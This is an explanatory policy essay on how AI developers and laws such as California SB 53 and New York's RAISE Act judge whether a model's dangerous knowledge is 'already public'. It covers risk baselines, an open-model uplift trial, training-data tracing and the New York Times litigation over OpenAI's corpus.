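2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

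Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it does not show by itself that open models increase the risk.

They analyzed two risks and reached different conclusions. They thought open models added little to the risk of attackers using automated tools to find software flaws, since such tools had existed for years and defenders could use them too. But they thought open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because non-experts could use them to make pictures of specific people and there was no good defense. On biology, they pointed out that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the information was also on the internet. This public-availability claim belongs under step 4.

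Advocates of open models understandably liked this approach. An open-weight model tends to look dangerous when assessors consider it alone, because nobody can recall it. If assessors compare it with what people already have, advocates can argue that a release changes little. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that release or support open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though most were at universities or research institutes.

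Developers of closed models had a more practical reason to adopt it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that a model's total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. But assessors can often tell whether one situation is worse than another without knowing how likely a catastrophe is in either.

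Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also let the assessor choose the baseline, which may be the world as it is, a more restricted release of the same model, or some hypothetical alternative.

### What "already" can mean

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates two baselines. The pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, where people can consult search engines, libraries and other people. The post-AI baseline also includes the models already available, especially those that increase risk the most. The researchers reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently say which baseline they used.

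Companies' policies in May 2025 used different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with "2023-level online resources". Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research or tools but gave no date, so its baseline might include any chatbot on the market. Even a 2023 baseline is not strictly pre-AI, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were public by then.

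The choice of baseline matters most when there are many releases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with only the 2021 internet get an old knitting machine working 5% of the time. Companies agree that a new model needs no extra safeguards if it raises the success rate by less than 10 percentage points. They then release ten models in turn, and each raises the rate by 6 points.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the 2021 internet |
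|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 17% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 35% | 6 points | 30 points |
| Tenth | 65% | 6 points | 60 points |

All ten releases pass with a post-AI baseline, but only the first passes with a pre-AI baseline. People are now 13 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start, although no release made much difference by its company's own measure. A company could also get around the limit by releasing more often. A model that added 12 points would fail the test, but two versions that added 6 points each would both pass.

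The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this problem "risk creep". According to the workshop paper, developers should state which baseline they use, publish more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because no single company controls the total.

### The case for comparing models with their rivals

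A pre-AI baseline can also give odd results. Suppose one company has released an open-weight model that explains knitting machines very well, and a second company is about to release an equally good one. If the second company's chatbot refuses questions about knitting machines, people can download the first company's model instead. The refusals annoy customers and cost money but may not stop anyone from fixing a machine.

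The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives three arguments against a fixed standard. It could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. And threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. A very old baseline also becomes less useful for choosing between models, because eventually every capable model will be far above it.

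Companies can use both baselines for different purposes. Under the Anthropic policy that the Forum describes, the company judged how dangerous a model would be without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered its competitors only when deciding what safeguards to require. This at least keeps the growth in total risk visible, even if the company then decides it can do little about it.

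Williams and colleagues found that 13 organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's provision was among the most detailed. OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause and said it would press the US government to act. Its original 2023 policy had reserved relaxing safeguards for an "extreme emergency".

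Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could meet such conditions. A company would have to measure a rival's model accurately and know about safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Companies can find it hard to measure even their own models. Anthropic, for example, was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

Even if a company got all this right, lowering its safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

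- People who want to do harm know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- Using both models together helps them no more than using one.

The first two conditions resemble premise 2 of the public-availability claim, that the person of concern could reach, find and understand the documents, except that they apply to a model instead of documents. An open-weight model that requires expensive hardware and some technical skill may be public in the same limited sense as a scanned report with a catalog number for a file name. A novice may simply use the most famous chatbot, so weakening that chatbot's safeguards could help someone who would never have found the other model. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths.

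They also worry that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow this down but not prevent it, since a company could keep such a promise by being only slightly more protective.

The brief gives the legal example of a worker who developed cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable. An assessor who asks only what one more company adds would find that none of the five made a difference, even though together they caused the disease.

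### The Beam trial

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection used a post-AI baseline for its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited" in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A model gets this rating if it neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threats compared with similar open-weight models.

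Part of the evidence was a trial with 20 people who had not studied science or engineering and had at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology project already described in published papers, using only the model they were given. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted points and on how far they got through the necessary stages.

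The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Only three people scored at all, two with Kimi K3 and one with Beam. If the models were equally helpful, chance would put at least two of those three in the Kimi K3 group half the time, so the data hardly support even a slight safety advantage for Beam. Reflection describes the result as evidence of such an advantage, though it acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and covers a single virus.

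Reflection also concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but every participant had a model, so the study had no internet-only control. Most participants made no real progress, which limits how much either model can have helped the typical one. The scores are weaker evidence about the most able novices. One person in ten got quite far with Kimi K3, and without a control it is unclear whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

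The trial was only one reason for the rating. Reflection also compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on tests of biological knowledge. On practical questions about work with human pathogens, where a score of 31% is better than the median expert's, Beam ranked first with 61%, though four other models were within about a percentage point. Beam also refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. Most of the others refused 35.9% or fewer.

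A model that answers such questions much better than most experts might look alarming against a pre-AI baseline, but it is ordinary against Reflection's, because all 13 models beat the 31% mark. Reflection says it took account of "the wide existing availability of comparable capability". If Kimi K3 and the others are already on people's computers, withholding Beam might have prevented little. But Beam is now available too, so the next developer can include it in the baseline.

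Reflection's argument about chemical weapons mixes the two baselines. The company says that Beam has about as much chemistry knowledge as its open-weight rivals, and that this knowledge amounts to "general, publicly available science". Its main evidence is a multiple-choice benchmark on which Beam scored 62.4% and the full set of models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Those scores support the comparison with other models, but showing that the knowledge is public would require a search for documents that contain it.

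### When the source is another model

Training-data attribution is useful mainly with a pre-AI baseline, where the alternative to the model is a collection of documents. With a post-AI baseline, it is more direct to ask a rival company's model the same question. If it gives the same answer, the answer was already available by that baseline, even if both companies' models learned it from private data and no public document contains it.

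The two baselines also become harder to separate as people publish text that models wrote. Suppose a repairer tells a chatbot that a spring from a modern sewing machine fits a 1960s knitting machine. The developer trains its next model on the conversation, and a user posts that model's answer on a hobby blog. A rival developer then trains a model on the blog. A perfect trace of the rival model's answer would lead to a public page containing the fact, so premise 1, that everything in the answer is in documents outside the model, would be true. But the page would not exist without the first developer's model. That developer could also cite the blog to show that the fact was already public when it released a later model.

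Pages like that blog may be common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from the web archive Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text included text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has since risen by 8.1 points a year.

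The share varies a lot by type of page. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The best-connected sites had a lower share (11.6%) than the least-connected ones (27.5%), such as those of small businesses and hobbyists. A university page found by a trace is therefore less likely to contain a model's writing than an obscure blog, which is where an investigator might hope to find tacit knowledge.

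The 24% includes pages that people wrote themselves and then asked a chatbot to polish, so it is not the share of pages whose information came from a model. It also doesn't measure whether the facts were new. The detection programs make mistakes, too. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these across the whole sample, partly by checking how often the programs wrongly flagged pages from before 2022, but this kind of correction can't show who wrote a particular page. In October 2026, the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denied using AI, and the question was still open when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

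A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model, because developers filter the archive first. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps unwanted crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two of the archive's crawls had captured 36 such pages. The paper found only one in more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, so the filters had removed nearly all of them. But Nepenthes generates text by a much older and simpler method than a language model does. Filters that look for badly written text would probably let through far more of a chatbot's fluent prose.

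If Common Crawl captured a page in 2019, a person almost certainly wrote it, and the information was public before modern chatbots existed. A page from 2025 shows only that the information is public now. A fact that first appears online in 2025 did not necessarily come from a chatbot, since a person may have discovered it, or it may have been in a library book for decades.

AI-written pages affect trials as well as traces. Zhang and colleagues kept AI summaries out of their control group's search results, but not chatbot-written web pages. An internet-only control in 2026 is therefore no longer a purely pre-AI baseline. Lawmakers face the same difficulty in defining what is already public. California's law on the most advanced models refers to information from "a source other than a foundation model", which excludes a rival's chatbot but does not obviously exclude a blog that repeats what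 the chatbot wrote.

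## What laws and risk frameworks ask to be shown, and who could show it

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, includes a version of the public-availability claim. The law requires companies that train the largest AI models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these do not include the risk from information that a model gives out if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. The other source cannot be a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots.

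New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion, word for word. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that aligned the act with California's law, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What depends on the exclusion

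Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
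- evade the control of its developer or user

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. If a risk fits the exclusion, the developer can leave it out of both documents.

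The exclusion could also matter after an attack. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a developer might argue that it had nothing to report because the attacker's information was already public. California's protection for employees who report a danger to the public also applies only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.

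The exclusion was not in the original bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee's staff described it as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a public source, which is a little stricter than the final wording. Another change removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Those auditors might have checked developers' arguments that the exclusion applies, which depend on what is in public documents.

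### The wording, piece by piece

Suppose a law like this covered advice on restoring harmoniums, and a chatbot told an owner how to re-cover the bellows. To use the exclusion, the developer would have to meet every part of it.

The exclusion applies to *information that a model outputs*. A trace fits this well in one respect, because it starts from an actual answer. But developers have to assess a model's risks before release, when it has given hardly any of the answers it will eventually give, so they can trace only a sample. If a developer traced 500 sample answers and found public sources for 480, the finding would cover only those 480. Most of the risk might come from the other 20 or from questions nobody thought to ask.

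The information must be *publicly accessible*. Neither law defines this phrase, so it could mean that anyone may lawfully read the source or that an ordinary person could find it. The museum report with a catalog number for a file name is accessible only in the first sense. The legislators used the present tense, so a page the developer copied in 2019 may not count if it has since vanished. A trace would find only the copy in the training corpus, and someone would then have to check whether the public can still get it.

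The most difficult requirement is *a substantially similar form*. Copyright lawyers use almost the same phrase, but a court would have little reason to borrow their test, because copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, while the danger from hazardous information is in the facts themselves. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in its copyright dispute with news publishers, quotes an earlier ruling in the case that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. By that standard, a chatbot's paraphrase of the museum report would not be in a similar form, even if it contained exactly the same facts.

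If "form" meant wording, the exclusion would rarely apply, because chatbots usually answer in new words. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, though the search covered only those publishers' work and the publishers dispute the sample. If "form" meant only that the same facts exist somewhere, the phrase would add nothing to the rest of the sentence. A sensible reading is probably somewhere in between and would consider how complete, organized and understandable the public version is.

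OpenAI's own brief makes it harder to argue that form is unimportant. The company describes how ChatGPT can read fifty web pages on a subject such as hurricanes or headphones and synthesize the key facts, and praises the technology for giving people facts "in whatever form is most useful to them". The brief is about fair use and doesn't discuss dangerous information. Still, if an answer about headphones is valuable partly because of its form, the same could be true of a hazardous answer. With tracing, an investigator could put the answer beside the public documents, but a person would have to judge whether their forms were similar.

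The information must also come from *a source*, in the singular. Courts often read a singular noun in a law to include the plural, so a developer could try to rely on several documents together. But the same facts scattered across forty pages are not much like one organized answer. Before Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, dozens of papers implied the connection but none stated it. Tracing is especially useful for this part of the exclusion because it can distinguish an answer that appears whole on one page from one that needs many pages.

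Finally, the source must be *other than a foundation model*. This leaves another gap, in addition to the one for blogs that repeat a chatbot's answers. A foundation model is by definition trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A specialized scientific model trained on one narrow kind of data might not qualify, so a developer could argue that its output is a permitted source.

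Answers based on a live web search are the easiest to trace to a public source. A chatbot that fetched a page while answering can link to it, and the fetch shows that the page was online that day. This requires no influence calculation, but someone still has to compare the answer with the page, because a chatbot can misread what it fetched.

### Information and assistance

Even if every part of the exclusion applies, it covers only the risk from information, but both laws define the danger as "expert-level assistance". Expert help involves more than reciting facts. In the pendulum clock example, public pages supported every sentence the model wrote, but no page could have contained a diagnosis of the owner's clock.

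How much the exclusion covers depends on how a court reads "information" and "assistance" together. A developer could argue that everything a chatbot writes is information, so the whole conversation is excluded if every sentence has a public source. That would leave "expert-level assistance" with little meaning for chatbots, which help people mainly by writing to them. A regulator could reply that the exclusion removes only the risk from the facts themselves, and that the developer must still count the risk from the chatbot choosing the right facts, putting them in order and correcting the user's mistakes.

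The regulator's reading fits the text better, since the legislators used "assistance" in one place and "information" in the other. But under that reading the exclusion would have little effect, because a chatbot that repeats a public page is probably not giving expert-level assistance anyway. Opponents of the bill who had asked for narrower definitions could reasonably say they expected a broader exclusion.

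Expert-level assistance is also different from uplift. In Amazon's trial, the model often gave expert-level instruction for the chemical plans without reaching the threshold for material uplift. A model like that might meet this part of the definition even though it provides little uplift.

The developer could still argue that the model would not "materially contribute" to the harm. Trials with an internet-only control would be the relevant evidence. If people do as well without the model, this argument could succeed even when no public source has the information in a similar form and the exclusion therefore does not apply. The exclusion could also apply to many individual facts even though the model contributes a great deal.

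### Who has to provide the evidence

Neither law specifies what evidence is enough to show that information is public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described California's bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. The developer is therefore the first to decide whether the exclusion applies. Neither law expressly requires the developer to list the risks it left out for this reason, so a reader of its published framework might not know that it relied on the exclusion.

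The main check is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that wrongly says its model's knowledge of a dangerous subject is all public has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Tracing could therefore be legally useful even though it misses many sources. A developer that had searched carefully and had people read the results could show why it believed its statement, and would find it easier to explain why the statement was reasonable than a developer that had not searched at all.

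It is less clear who would have to prove in court whether the information was public. People who rely on an exception to a law often have to prove that it applies to them. But this exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer accused of hiding such a risk could argue that the state must prove the information was *not* public. That would be hard, because a failed search doesn't establish it and only the developer can search the corpus.

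California has no easy way to settle these questions in advance. According to DWT, the state's law does not give the responsible agency broad power to make rules. Every year, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not of "catastrophic risk". A court might therefore have to interpret the exclusion for the first time in an enforcement case. The amendments cut the maximum penalty in such a case from $10 million to $1 million.

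New York has more options because its Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act. These could define "publicly accessible" or list acceptable evidence. From 2028, a new office in the department must also report every year and include any changes to the act that it recommends. The act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks, while California's law does not include the words "in detail". Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

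The New York State Legislature also included a provision preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. A developer could use this to blame a public website that the attacker had also read. Tracing would help show that the website contained the information, but the attacker's browsing history would be better evidence of where they got it.

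Both laws may also face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets.

### Standards that use a different test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted voluntary guidelines for developers. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers only marginal risk, meaning the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. The draft recommends that developers describe who might misuse the model, list the tasks that person would have to complete, and work out how the model would help with each one. They should then compare the model with the tools that people already have.

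Those tools include other AI models, which the state laws rule out as sources, so the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a rival's chatbot already explains how to re-cover harmonium bellows, but no public document does. Under NIST's draft, a second chatbot with the same knowledge adds little risk, but the state laws' exclusion does not apply to it. Now suppose everything is in public manuals, but no existing chatbot explains it well. A developer could try to use the exclusion, while the draft recommends considering whether the model makes misuse cheaper, more effective or more common.

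The draft also gives some support to 1a3orn's "blocker principle". It recommends accounting for physical obstacles, such as limits on materials, and notes that these may matter much more than a model does. An investigator could learn nothing about these obstacles from even a perfect trace, because they depend on people and equipment.

The guidelines have remained a draft. According to NIST, the January 2025 version took account of comments from more than 70 experts on an earlier draft. A second comment period closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed no final version in December 2025. The January draft cites a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked a few days after the draft's release.

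Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had used marginal risk in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency compared open-weight models with closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models at that time, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. That conclusion was about the models of 2024 and is mainly of historical interest, but the agency assessed marginal risk without having to find a public document for each answer.

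The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but signing it can help a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the risk that a model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers. A model can lower those barriers by explaining public information to someone who could not otherwise have understood it, so tracing the model's knowledge to public sources would not fully address the risk covered by the code.

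US export controls come closest to having a test that tracing could settle. Exporters need a license to send some technical information abroad, but the Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology that someone has already "published". Information can qualify if it is in a public library, in a publication that anyone may subscribe to, or on a website open to the public. The exporter does not have to show that a novice could find or understand it. If a trace led to an unclassified manual on the open shelves of a public library, the main remaining question would be whether the manual contained the same information.

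Since 2020, the regulations have made an exception for computer files that a 3D printer or automated machine tool can use directly to make a gun. These files remain covered even after someone posts them online. Officials evidently thought such a file was different from a published description of the same gun because it saves the user so much skilled work.

| Standard | Mainly concerned with | Comparison |
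|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Information | Sources other than foundation models |
| "Expert-level assistance" in the same laws | Capability | What an expert could provide |
| NIST draft | Added risk | Existing tools, including other models |
| NTIA report | Added risk | Closed models and existing technology |
| EU code | Capability and added risk | Existing barriers to an attack |
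| US export controls | Information | None, only whether someone has published it |

### Who has the corpus

Anyone can trace an OLMo model's answers to its training data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes that data. But people worry most about more capable models, and the leading companies keep their corpora private. Someone who downloads an open-weight model without its corpus can study its parameters but has no training documents to rank.

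An outsider can still search the open web and libraries for documents that support the model's answer. OpenAI says it trained its models partly on a filtered version of Common Crawl, so a search of that free archive would cover some of the same pages. But OpenAI also built datasets from many other websites, and the outsider can't see what the filter removed. If the search finds nothing, the outsider can't tell whether the model learned the answer from private data or an overlooked page, or whether it worked the answer out.

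The disclosure rules help very little with this, because they don't let anyone look up a particular sentence in the training data. The EU's training-data summaries describe a corpus in broad categories. California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers to post a general description of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. An investigator who reads that a company used "private datasets" learns only that a private source is possible.

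SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to summarize how far third parties were involved in their risk assessments, but not to give those third parties the training corpus. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators review developers' documentation, including a representative part of the data used for each test. It also recommends that developers measure how much their training data overlaps with their test questions, since a model may have memorized the answers. Measuring this overlap requires searching the corpus, so developers who follow the advice will already have built some of the tools they need for tracing.

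Developers have other reasons to build tracing tools, but much less reason to share them. A developer can use tracing to find the pages behind a false answer, remove data that makes a model worse, or choose better data for the next model, all without giving outsiders access. Letting outsiders trace answers would reveal to competitors how the developer selects its data, and could expose users' conversations or give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

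A company could instead give outsiders limited access. It might share a source's address but not its text, or let them search only the public web pages in the corpus. The second option would suit a company that wanted to defend the claim that the knowledge is already public, but the test would be biased. Such a search can find pages that support an answer, but it can never show that the model learned the answer from a private conversation.

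### The New York Times case

The best-documented attempt by outsiders to search a closed corpus is part of the copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and two months later asked for documents showing how much of its content was in the training data. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently and a search would take either side a very long time.

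The court then had OpenAI set up what the parties called a sandbox, a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could inspect the training data on laptops OpenAI provided. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the Times and the Daily News, asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during the inspection. They say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance, and that it shut down searches in progress.

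In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was using incorrectly. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the Times only needed to run its searches again. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run for them.

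Their most serious accusation is that OpenAI could have searched for their articles all along. They say it had done so before the first lawsuit, and that this came out only in April 2026, when OpenAI's representative, Vincent Monaco, testified a second time. They point to an internal project called Giraffe. During the dispute, OpenAI had said that the Giraffe tool they identified did not work in a way that matched their request.

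This accusation is hard to judge from the public record. Large parts of Monaco's testimony are blacked out in the court copy of the motion, and many of the remaining details concern searches of ChatGPT conversations, not the training data. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search both the conversations and the training data (MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement to PYMNTS (*OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit* (2026)). In its formal reply in August, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)).

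No ruling on the motion had become public by early December. Even a ruling might not establish how well OpenAI can search its training data, because the main penalties the publishers want concern the chat logs. For example, they want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on its sample of 20 million conversations. The training data comes up mainly in their request for legal and expert fees, which would cover their time in the sandbox.

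OLMoTrace already searches a whole corpus for exact matches in seconds, so the technical obstacle is smaller than it may have looked in 2024. OpenAI may have had nothing like it at the time of the hearing, but its statement is not evidence that such a search is impractical for a company of its size.

Tracing a hazardous answer would be harder than the publishers' search. They had copies of their own articles and could search for the exact words. Someone tracing an answer usually doesn't know what the source looks like, or whether there is only one, and has to read the results to see whether they support the answer. If the publishers' search took months, an outside investigator in a similar room might need far longer. The publishers also got their access through a lawsuit. The families suing over the Florida State shooting might eventually get similar access, but an independent researcher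 who doubts a company's claim has no lawsuit in which to ask for it.

### The danger of publishing a trace

Suppose a developer traces its model's hazardous answers and finds a public source for each one. To convince skeptics, it would have to show them the sources. But a list of documents that together contain everything in a hazardous answer would also be a reading list for anyone who wanted to do harm, and it would help them avoid misleading pages that might otherwise have slowed them down.

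Publishing the list would also change the facts it was meant to establish. Before publication, the documents might be scattered, badly labeled and hard to tell from inaccurate ones, so premises 2 and 3 of the claim would be false for most people. Afterwards, anyone could find the right documents and know that they belonged together, which would make the developer's claim more accurate but also increase the danger.

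In the hydrogen bomb case, the US government classified the Argonne physicists' letter even though the sources they listed were public. The letter in effect traced Morland's article to those sources. Classifying it made sense if the government thought the sources were dangerous mainly because someone had picked them out, but it also kept the public from checking whether the information had ever been secret.

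SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers black out parts of the documents they publish when public safety or national security requires it. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests that developers might share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities. A developer could therefore publish the share of sampled answers for which it found public sources, and withhold the sources.

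Readers would struggle to evaluate such a figure because they could not tell whether the sources were popular websites or obscure technical papers, whether they had been online all along, or whether they supported the answers. Chang and colleagues found that it is easy to misjudge whether a source supports an answer, even for simple facts. A developer also has an incentive to count doubtful cases as public.

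More detail would help attackers as well as readers. If a company disclosed that most of its sources for a subject came from one kind of forum, attackers could narrow their search considerably. Disclosing that a particular answer had no public source could be worse, because it would point attackers to information they can get only from the model.

The full list could instead go to a few experts bound to keep it secret. They could read the documents, try to find them as a member of the public would, and report whether the developer's conclusion was fair. Under the five-year rule, the unredacted version of anything the developer published with redactions should still exist if investigators ask for it. But neither law requires a developer to run a trace or any official to check one. The Institute also warns that information about some weapons risks is closely guarded and that developers may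 not have access to the experts they need.

Everyone else would have to trust the result. 1a3orn's complaint about Anthropic's unpublished evidence of danger would apply equally to a developer that used a secret trace to argue that its model was safe.
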